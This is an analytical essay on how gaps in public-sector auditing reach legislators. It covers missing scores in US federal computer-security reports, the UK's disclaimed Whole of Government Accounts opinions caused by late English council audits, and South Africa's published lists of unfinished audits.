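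None of these slips is serious alone, but together they make it hard to follow an omission from one year to the next, because "N/A" has so many meanings. It can mean that an inspector general asked for no score, ran short of staff, gave too little detail or gave no answer. It can also mean that the agency was missing from that year's table, or that its score was in the table but later disappeared. In two tables of network measures, Defense is marked "N/A" because it was exempt. The tables could have used a separate code for each case without taking up more space.

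### Are the missing agencies worse than the rest?

Most readers who see an average of 76% will assume that the missing agencies are similar to the others. That is reasonable if the agencies are missing by chance, but the average is biased if whatever kept them out of the table also affected their security. The error is the share of agencies missing multiplied by the difference between the average for the agencies in the table and the average for the missing ones.

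An agency with no computer staff is likely to have weak security and may also fail to send in its answers. But the loss of audit staff at Commerce is little evidence of how good the department's own security was.

Agencies that were added to these reports late offer a partial test of whether missing agencies were weaker. Four small agencies received their first scores in fiscal 2014: 100, 56, 47 and 36. They averaged 60, compared with 76 for the 34 agencies that had also been scored the year before. Five more were added in 2015, with scores of 95, 89, 56, 47 and 28. They averaged 63, compared with 70 for the rest. The newcomers were weaker on average in both years, but this is suggestive at best because there are only nine of them and their scores vary widely. Two scored 100 and 95, so a missing agency can also be an excellent one.

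Of the three agencies that had no score in 2013 for lack of detail, only the Office of Special Counsel had one by 2015, and its 28% tied for the second-lowest of the 43. Another of the three, the Thrift Investment Board, runs the retirement savings plan for federal employees and the armed forces. GAO's *Information Security* (2014) reports that the Board had a significant data breach in 2012. The Board had no score for three years, and its breach is a reason to doubt that agencies without scores are average.

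In one case the omitted figure is known. OMB reported in fiscal 2015 that automated checks of security settings covered 92% of the computers in civilian agencies. It left the Defense Department out of this average but disclosed in a note that Defense had reported 0%. The zero may not mean that Defense did no checks, since the department blamed a change of reporting tools for a very low figure on a related measure. Without the note, though, a reader who assumed that Defense resembled the civilian agencies would have overestimated its reported figure by 92 points.

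### The agencies outside the table

GAO also looked for small agencies that were missing from the table altogether, rather than marked "N/A". It found that 55 of the 129 small agencies registered to use the government's online reporting system had never reported on their security programmes as of March 2013. The Department of Homeland Security, which collected the data, sent reminders but told GAO that it could not force agencies to comply.

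GAO's counts and the budget office's table show how the number of small agencies shrank before Congress saw any scores:

| Small agencies, fiscal 2013 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered to report | 129 |
| Had reported at least once by March 2013 | 74 |
| Reported for fiscal 2013 | 57 |
| Listed in the table of inspectors general's results | 38 |
| Had a score | 35 |

Of the 129 small agencies, 35 had scores, or 27%, compared with 92% of the 38 in the table. By the bounds formula, the average for all 129 was between 21 and 94. If the 94 agencies without scores resembled the nine newcomers, which averaged 62, the average for all 129 would be about 66, ten points below the average for the 35 with scores. The count of 129 is too low, because GAO found an agency that had never registered.

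The gap left by the 55 silent agencies is much less alarming when measured by size instead of by number. All the small agencies together employ about 90,000 people. The gap at Defense involves only one agency, but that agency has 3.6 million user accounts. Headcount can understate the risk, though, because an agency with few employees may hold the financial records of millions of people.

GAO examined six small agencies. It picked the Thrift Investment Board because of the breach and chose the other five at random, one from each of five groups, two of which consisted of agencies that were not reporting. GAO acknowledges that six agencies are too few to represent the rest, but the results show how an agency can escape oversight. Two of the six had none of the security programme elements that the law requires. Officials at one said they hadn't known they had to assess their risks. The other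 agency believed the budget office had excused it from FISMA, but the budget office said that it had never granted such a waiver and that the law did not allow one.

The James Madison Memorial Fellowship Foundation, which funds graduate study for teachers of the US Constitution, told GAO that it had operated since 2010 on the understanding that it was exempt. It had three full-time employees and one half-time. The chief information officer of the National Endowment for the Humanities argued that small agencies lack dedicated computer staff and should not face the same requirements as large ones. GAO answered that every agency should assess its risks and choose safeguards that match them.

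The complaint is partly fair, because a full yearly evaluation of a four-person office may cost more than it is worth. That is a reason for a lighter evaluation or an openly declared exemption, but it doesn't justify leaving an agency out of the report without telling Congress, as happened to the 55 agencies.

GAO recommended that the budget office list in its annual report the agencies that had not reported. The reports already had an appendix naming the small agencies that did submit data, so the budget office needed only to add the other names. The office generally agreed with the recommendation. It also agreed to give Congress information on how small agencies protect personal data, and by 2016 it had done so.

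The budget office never published the list. In its follow-up to *Information Security* (2014), GAO marked that recommendation "Closed – Not Implemented", noting that the office's March 2018 report did not identify the missing agencies and that the office had given no sign that it would do so in future. GAO did not record a reason. The office may have followed only the recommendation to add privacy results because that meant publishing more about agencies that had cooperated, whereas the list would have embarrassed those that had not, and perhaps the office responsible for overseeing them.

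### What the 2021 summaries disclosed

By fiscal 2021, Congress was receiving a separate summary for each agency. Each summary in the White House's *FISMA FY 2021 Annual Report to Congress* has ratings in five areas from both the agency's chief information officer and its inspector general, followed by a self-assessment and an "Independent Assessment". This format makes a gap easier to see, because it appears as an empty space under the agency's name, next to the agency's own account.

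Two of the first nine summaries, those for the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation and the Commission of Fine Arts, have "N/A" for all five inspector-general ratings and no text under the independent assessment. These gaps are easier to spot than the one at Commerce in 2014, but harder to interpret because the White House gives no reason for them.

In its self-assessment, the Commission of Fine Arts wrote that its greatest risk was the lack of knowledgeable, dedicated computer and security staff, and it had a "High Risk" rating for protecting its systems. The Advisory Council reported in its self-assessment that outdated systems had been a significant concern and that it had to replace them over several years because its budget was tight. Both agencies seem to have had the kind of problem that makes an independent evaluation most useful.

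Other summaries have text in the right place that doesn't read like an outsider's judgement:

- The Armed Forces Retirement Home's independent assessment begins with a sentence that also appears, almost word for word, in its self-assessment. It describes what the yearly risk assessment is meant to check but gives hardly any results.
- The Barry Goldwater Scholarship Foundation, which has two employees and five computers, wrote its independent assessment in the first person plural. It stated openly that it had no inspector general of its own.
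- The Administrative Conference of the United States has a short paragraph saying that yearly audits confirm that there are no vulnerabilities. It names no auditor and gives no findings, yet all five ratings are at the second-highest level.

The Commission on Civil Rights hired an independent auditor, but the evaluation it describes is for fiscal 2019. Its ratings may be based on newer work, since the agency reports an overall result for 2021. However, a member of Congress could not tell from the summary whether anyone independent had examined the agency that year.

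The remaining three summaries are clearer. The African Development Foundation's is the best. In one sentence, it names the outside audit firm and gives the size of the sample the firm tested, four of the agency's 11 systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's inspector general gives an overall rating and the number of recommendations. The American Battle Monuments Commission's auditor also writes as an outsider, though in less detail.

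Nine summaries, mostly of very small agencies, can't show how common these faults were across the government. They are also about five years old, so Congress may be getting better information now. The fiscal 2021 layout improved on the old tables by giving every listed agency a visible place for an independent judgement. But the White House let some agencies leave that place blank without explanation, and let others fill it with their own descriptions of themselves. The second fault is worse for a reader counting gaps, because a blank is easy to spot, while a self-description under the heading "Independent Assessment" looks like an outside evaluation.

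## How did late council audits in England leave the whole UK government's accounts without an opinion?

Unfinished audits of English councils have left Parliament without an audit opinion on the accounts of the entire UK public sector. The effect was wider than in the American reports, where each missing evaluation left one row blank and made the average less certain.

The Treasury combines the accounts of over 10,000 bodies, including ministries, hospitals, schools and councils, into one set called the Whole of Government Accounts. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office (NAO), audits them for Parliament. He issued a disclaimed opinion on the accounts for 2022–23, 2023–24 and 2024–25, meaning that he had too little evidence to judge them. In each year, most English councils had sent the Treasury either figures without a completed audit or no figures at all.

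### How the backlog built up

The Audit Commission, an independent public corporation, used to oversee council audits in England. *Whole of Government Accounts set to be disclaimed again* (Dunton, 2025) traces the crisis to the coalition government's decision, more than a decade ago, to scrap the commission. A 2014 act then divided responsibility among several organisations.

Will Garton, a senior official at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), also blamed that division when he gave evidence to MPs in December 2025. He explained that the accounting regulator supervised audit quality, the NAO wrote the code of practice and a company called Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) hired the auditors, but nobody was in charge of the whole system (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

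Clive Betts, a Labour member of the committee, recalled that abolishing the Audit Commission was supposed to save money and lower audit fees. Garton said fees had since been too low. England also had no public-sector auditors for its councils, unlike Scotland and Wales, where he said things were better. It relied on private firms, and few wanted the work. Six firms now hold the contracts for more than 99% of eligible bodies, according to PSAA (2025).

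The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents councils, told MPs in September 2025 that the firms auditing councils did not have enough qualified auditors. Each audit also took more work, because regulators had made stricter demands after private-sector audit failures and because council accounts are complicated. The LGA denied that poor council governance was to blame. That seems mostly right, since the shortage of auditors affected councils across the country, but some councils did add to the delay. For 2023–24, 22 bodies failed to publish even their draft accounts in good time, according to *Treasury Minute* (Healey, 2026), a letter to the committee from MHCLG's top official.

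On 30 September 2023, auditors owed 918 overdue opinions on English councils' accounts, some several years late. The Local Government Association thinks the number would have passed 1,000 a year later if the government had not changed the due date. Only about 100 people in the country had the status needed to sign off a council audit. About 460 new audits fell due each year, so each person would have had to sign about 14 audits to complete those and clear the backlog in one year.

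John Kingman in 2018 and Tony Redmond in 2020 reviewed the arrangements and warned the government about them, but Garton said that the previous government had not accepted their recommendations.

### Ending audits by law

In July 2024, the new Labour government announced six "backstop" dates, legal deadlines by which councils must publish their accounts even if the audit is unfinished. An auditor who has not finished in time issues a disclaimed opinion. The dates below are from the government's guidance, *Local audit reform*. The LGA counted the disclaimed opinions at the first two deadlines. The figure of 188 for the third deadline is from *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026), an article by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body.

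| Accounts for | Deadline | Disclaimed opinions at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 and all earlier years | 13 December 2024 | 205 of 467 (2022–23 only) |
| 2023–24 | 28 February 2025 | 216 of 460 |
| 2024–25 | 27 February 2026 | 188 of 457 |
| 2025–26 | 31 January 2027 | |
| 2026–27 | 30 November 2027 | |
| 2027–28 | 30 November 2028 | |

The deadlines cleared almost all of the backlog, with only 34 opinions for 2018–19 to 2023–24 outstanding by March 2026. Auditors could stop working on accounts that were four or five years old and turn to recent ones. Healey reported that the share of opinions published by the deadline also rose, from 84% for 2022–23 to 87% for 2023–24 and 91% for 2024–25. Only two bodies were late with their draft accounts for 2024–25.

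But the auditors cleared the queue without examining any more of the old accounts. They closed hundreds of overdue audits unfinished, and nobody is likely to go back and complete them. Councillors and residents can now see from a disclaimed opinion that the accounts are unchecked, whereas an overdue audit might still have ended in a clean opinion.

The fall to 188 disclaimers is probably smaller than it looks. ICAEW compares this with 243 for the year before, but the LGA counted only 216 at the 2025 deadline, so the 243 probably includes opinions that auditors issued late. Compared at the same stage in both years, the number fell by 28, or 13%. Another 36 bodies still had no opinion for 2024–25 when ICAEW wrote, and some of those will also receive disclaimers.

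There was more progress in qualified opinions. Auditors gave 43 because of the 2026 deadline, up from eight the year before. A council that moves from a disclaimed to a qualified opinion has assurance on most of its accounts again. The number of clean opinions hardly changed, though ICAEW reports both a rise of six and a fall of one.

By 31 March 2026, auditors had delivered 433 opinions for 2024–25 and 24 were still outstanding, according to PSAA's *May 2026 update* (2026). Of the 433 delivered, 185 were clean and 240 were disclaimed or qualified because of the deadline.

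### Why one unfinished audit affects the next

A council's accounts for one year start from the closing figures of the year before, so an auditor who does everything right may still be unable to confirm the year's result if nobody audited those earlier figures. Suppose an auditor confirms that a council had reserves of £40 million on 31 March 2025. The council says it had £50 million a year earlier, and therefore reports a £10 million deficit for 2024–25. If the £50 million was never audited and the true figure was £44 million, the deficit was only £4 million, and the other £6 million was lost in an earlier year.

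To give a clean opinion, the auditor must therefore go back and check the opening balances. How long this takes depends on how much of the previous audit was finished. The work needs the same auditors whose shortage caused the backlog. The LGA reported that auditors had told many councils with a disclaimed opinion for 2023–24 to expect another for 2024–25, because there were too few staff to fully audit the new year and also rebuild assurance on earlier years.

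The government has made £49 million available for the extra audit work, and Garton said that fees had risen 150% in PSAA's latest round of contracts. MHCLG pays the grant only to councils that have published all the audited accounts due by the previous deadline, and by April 2026 it had withheld money from 14 bodies. As in Canada, though, more funding doesn't quickly increase the number of specialists.

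MHCLG has had to lower its expectations. In January 2025, it hoped that most councils would be free of disclaimers by the 2025–26 accounts. In December 2025, Garton told MPs that auditors had found the work more complex than they expected and could not meet this aim. He still hoped that no council would have a disclaimed or qualified opinion for 2027–28. By May 2026, Healey's ambition was to rebuild assurance by the 2027–28 accounts "in all but exceptional cases", and MHCLG was working on options for councils whose deep problems made them unlikely to manage this.

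The Public Accounts Committee warned in March 2026 that reorganising councils could "further hinder progress" on council audits, as Eichler (2026) reports in *PAC warns council reforms risk deepening audit crisis*. The government is replacing pairs of county and district councils with single authorities, mostly by April 2028.

A merged council takes its opening balances from its predecessors, so one predecessor's unaudited figures can cause problems even if the others had clean accounts. In April 2027, two new authorities will replace Surrey's county council and 11 districts, including Woking, which has property debts of over £2 billion. Garton called the complexity manageable and said that councils due for abolition must still publish accounts for their final years.

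### From council accounts to national accounts

Davies's office relies on the private firms' audits instead of auditing each council itself, and Davies reported that he had no practical way of getting the evidence elsewhere. The 2022–23 counts below come from the National Audit Office's announcement of the first disclaimer, the 2023–24 counts also come from the National Audit Office, and the 2024–25 counts come from Davies's report to the House of Commons, printed in HM Treasury's *Whole of Government Accounts 2024–25* (2026).

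| What English councils sent the Treasury | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited figures | 43 (10%) | 16 (4%) | 21 (5%) |
| Unaudited or disclaimed figures | 196 (46%) | 224 (55%) | 280 (69%) |
| Nothing | 187 (44%) | 167 (41%) | 107 (26%) |
| Councils that should have sent audited figures | 426 | 407 | 408 |

Sixty-one more councils sent figures for 2024–25 than for the year before, but only five more sent audited ones. Over two years, submissions rose from 239 to 301, while audited submissions halved. James Bowler, the Treasury's top official, agreed with Betts that authorities with missing data were becoming authorities with disclaimed accounts.

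The number of submissions rises when a council that had sent nothing sends unaudited figures. Rough figures are better than none for estimating the national total, but they do little for Davies, who needs evidence that the figures are right. He disclaimed an opinion for a third time because he judged that the missing data and the unaudited data could each have material and pervasive effects.

The Treasury's timetable partly explains why so few submissions were audited. Councils had to send their 2024–25 figures by 3 October 2025, almost five months before the backstop date. Of the 280 councils whose figures were unaudited when the Treasury began combining them, 127 later received disclaimed opinions. If the other 153 all completed their audits, waiting for them would have raised the audited total to 174, or 43% of English councils, up from 5%. Davies would still have lacked assurance on more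 than half of English councils unless many of the 107 missing councils had also used the extra time.

The problem has also spread beyond English councils. The 10,000 public bodies send the Treasury only about 660 returns, because many, such as academy schools, report in groups. Subtracting the missing and unaudited returns that Davies lists for each year from this total gives the number audited.

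| Audited returns | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English councils | 43 of 426 (10%) | 16 of 407 (4%) | 21 of 408 (5%) |
| All other bodies | 195 of 250 (78%) | 160 of 250 (64%) | 158 of 254 (62%) |
| Total | 238 of 676 (35%) | 176 of 657 (27%) | 179 of 662 (27%) |

Missing returns from outside English local government rose from 24 to 38 over the two years, while the total number of missing returns fell by 66. One of the unaudited returns for 2024–25 was the Welsh Government's. English councils are still by far the largest part of the problem, but fixing their audits would still leave more than a third of the returns from other bodies without a completed audit.

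### How much money is involved

The gap is smaller when measured by value, because central government holds most of the largest items, such as government debt. Unaudited returns made up 51% of the returns expected for 2024–25. By the Treasury's estimates, they accounted for about 24% of the public sector's assets, 22% of its spending and 13% of its liabilities. These percentages are approximate, because payments between public bodies cancel out in the national totals but may not cancel out in the figures for unaudited bodies. A year earlier, the unaudited share of assets was about 18%.

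The Treasury also estimates that leaving out the missing bodies overstates the public sector's net liabilities by £59.2 billion, or about 2%, because those bodies own more than they owe. It estimates that net expenditure is understated by £14.8 billion, or about 7%. The number of missing bodies fell from 201 to 145 in a year, but the estimated error in net liabilities grew from £50.6 billion to £59.2 billion.

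These estimates are getting less accurate because the Treasury uses the last figures each missing body sent, and 55 bodies have sent nothing for any year since 2020–21. If a council last reported spending £100 million five years ago and its costs have risen by 5% a year, it now spends about £128 million, and the Treasury's estimate is 22% too low. Davies warned that inflation had probably made the estimates too low overall.

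The Treasury at least discloses far more about missing bodies than the White House did about missing agencies. It publishes the number of missing and unaudited bodies and an estimate of their financial effect. In its notes, it also separates real changes from those caused by bodies joining or leaving the accounts. In the note on gold reserves, for example, it states that such movements had no effect on the total.

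### What the disclaimer takes away

Before 2022–23, the NAO had already qualified its opinion on the accounts three years in a row because of missing data, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury perm sec predicts NAO will reject next Whole of Government Accounts*. In those years, Parliament still had assurance on everything outside the named exceptions. The 2022–23 disclaimer removed that assurance for the whole set of accounts, including the parts that auditors had fully checked.

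Davies audits the accounts of individual ministries separately, so the late council audits do not affect them. The health department, for example, received a clean opinion for 2024–25. MPs can still rely on that opinion when they examine health spending, but they have no audited total for the public sector as a whole.

Even if every council audit had been finished, Davies would still have qualified his opinion on the national accounts because of other faults. For example, the Treasury leaves out English further education colleges, and councils value their roads by a different method from central government. He estimated that this difference in method understates assets by at least £114.2 billion, almost twice the estimated effect of the missing data on net liabilities.

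### Is it worth including councils at all?

The LGA suggested leaving councils out of the 2024–25 national accounts. It doubted that including them was worth the effort, because the Treasury wanted audited figures months before most councils could have them. The LGA proposed the exclusion as a temporary measure, to be reconsidered once the number of disclaimed opinions was clearly falling.

Leaving councils out would have saved some work, but it probably would not have led to a clean audit opinion. Davies already objects to the omission of colleges with about £14 billion of assets, because official statisticians class them as public sector. Councils are much larger, so leaving them out would have given him good evidence that the accounts were seriously incomplete, which under the auditing rules points towards an adverse opinion. The 96 missing or unaudited returns from other bodies would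 also have remained.

The Treasury chose the opposite course. Bowler told MPs there was a trade-off between timeliness and quality, and that "we are choosing timeliness". He argued that unaudited figures are better than none, because gaps in the accounts would make it difficult to compare them with earlier years. His colleague Conrad Smewing said MPs were missing the "glass-half-full point" that more councils were now sending figures.

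The Treasury published the 2024–25 accounts in June 2026, earlier in the cycle than any since 2017–18. Publishing this early makes sense for economists studying broad trends in debt or pensions, but it is harder to defend for anyone who needs to know whether a particular council's figures are correct.

Chris Kane, a member of the Public Accounts Committee, objected to officials describing as "aspirations" something councils are legally required to do. Bowler conceded that the Treasury had been over-optimistic, but said he did not control councils and could not do their jobs for them. After the third disclaimer, the committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, saw promising signs but said the government's programme was "a long way off delivering" (Dunton, 2026, *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year*).

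Davies takes a position between the two. He called the national accounts a useful tool despite his disclaimer, and he welcomed the reforms. But he expects rebuilding to take several rounds of audits, and he may have to disclaim or qualify his opinion until it is complete.

MHCLG says it has other ways of spotting a council in trouble. Garton said it uses financial models, inspection reports and regular conversations with the sector, and that none of the recent cases of councils in severe financial difficulty had really surprised it. But the committee had earlier found that MHCLG did not know of a problem at Barnet Council until the council issued a formal financial warning after unlawful pension transactions in 2020, as Local Government Lawyer reported. A ministry that watches budgets and reserves may well foresee a council running out of money, but it is less likely to notice an unlawful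 transaction, which an auditor might find by testing the records.

### The Local Audit Office

The government launched the Local Audit Office at the start of December 2026. *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the office will appoint and oversee the auditors of councils, police and fire bodies and set their standards, taking on its full duties in stages until April 2027. PSAA's staff are due to move there by then. Ministers can ask the office to examine a council that is persistently late or produces inadequate accounts, and the public will see a summary of the findings.

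Betts asked why a new office would help when the problem seemed to be a lack of auditors. Garton answered that the system needed one body in charge, and that the same legislation would end the rule that allowed only about 100 partners to sign audits. This should remove one bottleneck. But the office will depend at first on the same six firms, whose contracts PSAA has extended to cover accounts up to 2029–30. According to its *Local Audit Transition Plan*, the government also plans to create some public-sector audit teams, which would do more to increase the number of auditors.

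The reform also reduces the amount of auditing required. From 2025–26, the government raised the upper limit for smaller authorities' lighter audit regime from £6.5 million to £15 million. This frees auditors for larger councils but means some small ones are checked less thoroughly.

Bill Butler, who chairs both PSAA and the new office, told MPs in June 2026 that local audit had left "intensive care" but was still in "high dependency" (Lepper, 2026, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*). The office's first big test is the 31 January 2027 deadline for the 2025–26 accounts. In February, MHCLG plans to publish a list of the bodies that missed it. The ministry is also consulting until 8 February on deadlines for the 2028–29 and 2029–30 accounts, according to MHCLG's *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026), so councils may still be working to special deadlines after the last of the six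 backstop dates.

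## How do legislatures learn what was not audited, and does it help?

Each year, South Africa's national auditor sets a cut-off date and publishes a list of the public bodies whose audits it had not finished by then, with a reason for each. England's housing ministry plans a similar list for February 2027. Most legislatures have to piece this information together from footnotes, empty table cells and answers to members' questions.

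### What each channel tells a legislator

| Channel | Example | Names the body | Gives the cause | Gives the size of what is missing | Gives a completion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote | US Commerce Department's computer security, 2014 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Blank cell | Two small US agencies, 2021 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Disclaimed opinion | UK Whole of Government Accounts | Only the accounts as a whole | Yes | Yes, with Treasury estimates | No |
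| Named list | South Africa's national audits, 2024 | Yes | Yes, in three broad groups | Partly | No, but it marks audits finished since |
| Testimony | Canada's five dropped audits, 2019 | Names the subjects | Only under questioning | Roughly | No |
| Statutory notice | South Africa's late municipal audits | Yes | Yes | Not required | Not required |

A question from one Canadian MP led the auditor to tell MPs which audits it had dropped. A statutory notice is more dependable because the auditor must send it whether or not anyone asks. Footnotes and disclaimed opinions rarely reveal an audit that never began, but a list of the full audit universe can if the auditor marks what was not audited.

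None of the six examples includes an expected completion date, which would help a legislator tell a short delay from a lasting gap. England's backstop dates come closest, but they fix only the day an auditor must stop. The Audit Office of South Australia deals with this by publishing a second report on agencies it left out of its main one, some because their audits were unfinished. One such report covers 104 opinions, 19 of which were not clean.

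### South Africa's list of unfinished audits

The Auditor-General of South Africa's *National and Provincial Audit Outcomes* (2024) covers 415 departments, public entities, colleges and legislatures. On 15 September 2024, the cut-off date for the 2023–24 results, the audits of 38 of them (9%) were unfinished.

| Reason given | Audits | Bodies named include |
|---|---|---|
| No accounts submitted | 10 | South African Airways, the Post Office, the arms maker Denel, the national student aid scheme |
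| Accounts submitted late | 12 | The Land Bank, the Unemployment Insurance Fund, the Border Management Authority |
| Delays during the audit | 16 | The departments of Home Affairs and Correctional Services, the passenger rail agency |

The office also marked how many years each body had submitted its accounts late or not at all, so MPs could tell repeat offenders from newcomers such as the Border Management Authority. By 22 November, auditors had finished 20 of the 38 audits, and the office added those results.

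The third reason, "delays during the audit process", is the weakest on the list because either side could have caused the delays. Any delays from a shortage of audit staff would presumably be counted here, along with those from missing records or disputes.

Most of the missing audits were of bodies that the office classes as "high-impact", meaning that they have the greatest effect on people's lives and on government finances. Of the 204 high-impact bodies among the 415, 29 (14%) had no result at the cut-off, compared with nine (4%) of the others.

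Some of the named bodies also owe the auditor money. According to the Parliament of South Africa (2025), audited bodies owed the auditor 1.83 billion rand in July 2025, up from 1.35 billion in March. Denel owed 82 million and the Post Office 63 million. Neither had submitted accounts for 2023–24, so they were adding to the auditor's workload as well as its cash shortage.

The next national report, on 2024–25, covers 417 bodies and has a cut-off date of 15 September 2025, according to the South African Accounting Academy's *AGSA* (2026). The number of missing audits has probably fallen. Paoli reports in *State audit regressions show impunity culture worsening* that 159 bodies, or 41%, submitted accounts with material errors. If that is 41% of the bodies whose accounts the auditors tested, they tested between 384 and 392, leaving 25 to 33 of the 417 without a result. Auditor-General Tsakani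 Maluleke also describes a significant improvement in late and missing accounts at state-owned companies in Corruption Watch's *Clean audits still a long way off for most PFMA auditees*.

The municipal figures are much better. The Auditor-General of South Africa's *Consolidated General Report on Local Government Audit Outcomes*, published in June 2026, has results for 255 of the country's 257 municipalities. The two missing on 30 April 2026 were both in the Free State. Nala had submitted its accounts late, and its audit was complete by the end of May. Maluti-A-Phofung had not submitted any accounts.

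### Do bodies with late audits have worse accounts?

Late audits in South Africa have mostly had worse results. Of the 377 national and provincial audits finished by the September 2024 cut-off, 67 (18%) ended in a qualified, adverse or disclaimed opinion, compared with 11 (55%) of the 20 finished in the following ten weeks.

Late audits probably also explain most of the rise in disclaimed opinions for 2022–23. At the cut-off in September 2023, the Auditor-General of South Africa (2023) reported five disclaimed opinions and 31 unfinished audits for that year. A year later, only eight audits for 2022–23 were still unfinished, and the number of disclaimed opinions had risen to 15. Late audits may not explain the whole increase, because the total number of bodies fell from 418 to 412 over the same period.

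This makes comparisons between years easy to misread. In its 2024 presentation, the office printed the updated figure of 15 disclaimers for 2022–23 directly above a figure of five for 2023–24. The number at the cut-off was five in both years, but an MP could conclude that disclaimers had fallen by two thirds.

The results for 19 state-owned groups have the same flaw. For 2023–24, ten groups had clean opinions on their accounts and the other nine had no result yet. A year earlier, eight of the 18 groups with results had a qualified or disclaimed opinion. The apparent improvement may not be real, because the nine missing results could include qualified or disclaimed opinions.

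The pattern probably arises because bodies with poor records take longer to prepare accounts and auditors who find problems take longer to finish. But a late audit doesn't always mean bad accounts. Formal disputes over findings delayed the 2024–25 audits of Cape Town, Ekurhuleni and Johannesburg. Cape Town then received a clean opinion and Ekurhuleni a qualified one. Johannesburg received a clean opinion on its combined accounts, which include the companies it owns, and a qualified one on its separate accounts.

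### What the law makes auditors report

Under South African law, an Auditor-General who can't finish a municipality's audit within three months of receiving its accounts must promptly send the reasons to the municipality, the provincial legislature and Parliament, according to Daily Maverick's coverage of Cape Town's late audit. By 31 October each year, the Auditor-General must also notify Parliament of municipalities that have submitted no accounts.

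*Summary of 2022-23 Audit Outcomes* (2023), a briefing for Parliament's public accounts committee, describes the rule for national bodies. If a minister has not presented a body's annual report and audited accounts within six months of the end of the financial year, the minister must give the legislature a written explanation. The Auditor-General may then issue a special report on the delay. It makes sense to give ministers the duty to explain, because 22 of the 38 delays in 2024 began with late or missing accounts.

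US inspectors general have detailed duties to report obstruction, but few duties to report work they didn't do. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, as amended, each one reports by 30 April and 31 October every year. The agency head must pass the report to Congress within 30 days and may attach comments.

An inspector general who believes an agency has unreasonably refused to provide information must tell the agency head without delay and summarise the refusal in the next half-yearly report. The report must also describe any agency attempt to interfere with the office's independence, including by restricting or significantly delaying access to information, or by using budget constraints designed to limit the office's work. At the Defense Department, the Secretary can stop an audit on national security grounds, but the inspector general must inform congressional committees within 30 days.

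The act requires less reporting on unfinished work. Inspectors general must list the reports they issued and describe the circumstances of any audit, inspection or evaluation that they closed without making it public. This may cover an audit abandoned halfway, depending on how an office interprets "closed". The act does not require them to list audits still in progress or planned audits that never started.

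Inspectors general have one way to tell Congress that they lack money. If they think the President's proposed budget would substantially inhibit their work, the budget sent to Congress must include their comments. But those comments don't have to name any dropped audits. The act would therefore have done little to reveal the Commerce Department's missing 2014 score, because nobody had obstructed the inspector general.

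### How many national audit offices can report freely

The INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* draws on a survey of 166 national audit offices. Three quarters said they were fully free to submit their audit reports, but 16% said they had been severely obstructed. Fewer (66%) said they could publish reports freely, and 14% said they could not publish at all. On average, offices published 69% of their reports, down from 77% in the 2020 survey.

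The survey also asked offices whether they met INTOSAI's coverage targets. For two kinds of audit, their answers can be compared with more detailed assessments of individual offices.

| Kind of audit | Target | Offices that say they meet it | Assessed offices that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Audit at least 75% of accounts received | 68% | 46% |
| Compliance | Choose by documented risk and cover at least 60% of bodies by value | 55% | 23% |
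| Performance | Spend 20% of resources on these audits or complete ten reports | 56% | |

The gaps between the last two columns don't prove that offices exaggerate, because the assessments cover fewer offices and were done over several years, so some offices may have improved since. But separate PEFA assessments also found that about 46% met the financial target. A legislature should probably not rely on its auditor's account of coverage unless the auditor publishes the figures behind it.

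The financial target also excludes accounts that were never submitted. By September 2024, South Africa's audit office had finished 93% of the national and provincial audits for which it had received accounts, but this figure leaves out the ten bodies that had submitted none.

### When legislatures acted, and when they got used to the gap

Canada's auditor eventually got more money after MPs backed its request. England's government responded to the backlog of council audits by setting deadlines, which reduced the number of overdue audits but left hundreds of accounts unchecked. When a gap is published as a single number, governments will probably try to improve the number before closing the gap. A count of completed audits in which the auditor gave an opinion would have been harder to improve without doing the audits.

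In August 2014, 47 US inspectors general wrote jointly to congressional committees to complain that agencies, including the Justice Department and the Peace Corps, were withholding records from them. In December 2016, Congress passed the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which confirmed their right to agency records. The complaint was unusually easy to act on because it concerned a specific legal dispute that Congress could settle without spending much money.

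South Africa's municipalities are the best case for combining disclosure with sanctions. The Citizen's *Municipalities* reported ten unfinished municipal audits in 2024, up from one in 2021. Seven municipalities with a combined budget of 6.85 billion rand were habitually late with their accounts. For 2024–25, only two audits were unfinished at the cut-off, and 98% of municipalities submitted their accounts on time, up from 92% three years earlier. The counts of unfinished audits are only roughly comparable, because a later cut-off date gives auditors longer to finish.

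The Auditor-General of South Africa credits support and pressure from national and provincial governments, and powers Parliament gave the office in 2019. If auditors find a breach of the law that causes serious loss or harm, they notify the official in charge. Failing to submit accounts can count as such a breach. If the official doesn't act, the Auditor-General can order a remedy and eventually issue a "certificate of debt", which makes the official repay the loss personally. The office issued its first certificate in the year before the June 2026 report, to a municipal manager who had failed to act on a financial loss.

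The same powers apply to national bodies, where progress came later, if at all. Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *2020/21 PFMA Audit Outcomes* reports that 37 of 425 audits were unfinished for 2020–21. The number was 31 for 2022–23 and 38 for 2023–24, though part of that last rise may be due to a cut-off date two weeks earlier in 2024. Still, several years of published lists had not brought the number down by then. The list may have helped municipalities more because provincial governments were also pressing them to submit, but the figures can't separate the effects of the list, the pressure and the new powers.

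MPs can also tire of hearing the same bad news. The Citizen's *'Same story year after year'* reports South African MPs' complaints about repeated poor results. In May 2025 the committee that oversees the auditor was still expressing concern about municipalities that kept submitting accounts late (Parliament of South Africa, 2025). Parliament later resolved to pay more attention to whether officials face consequences. Yet the minister for local government presented the required yearly reports on municipal performance for 2021–22 to 2023–24 only in December 2025. Maluleke's office found that mayors and provincial leaders rarely acted when it referred unresolved cases to them. Seven municipalities have now had disclaimed opinions for three to ten years.

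Britain's Parliament has received three disclaimers in a row on the national accounts, and Congress saw "N/A" for the Defense Department in each of the yearly reports. In both cases the disclosure had become routine, and no one faced a penalty if the same gap appeared the following year.

### The case against disclosing every gap

Publishing past gaps mainly informs legislators and the public. Officials might learn from a full list that no auditor is watching them, but an agency can already tell whether auditors have visited.

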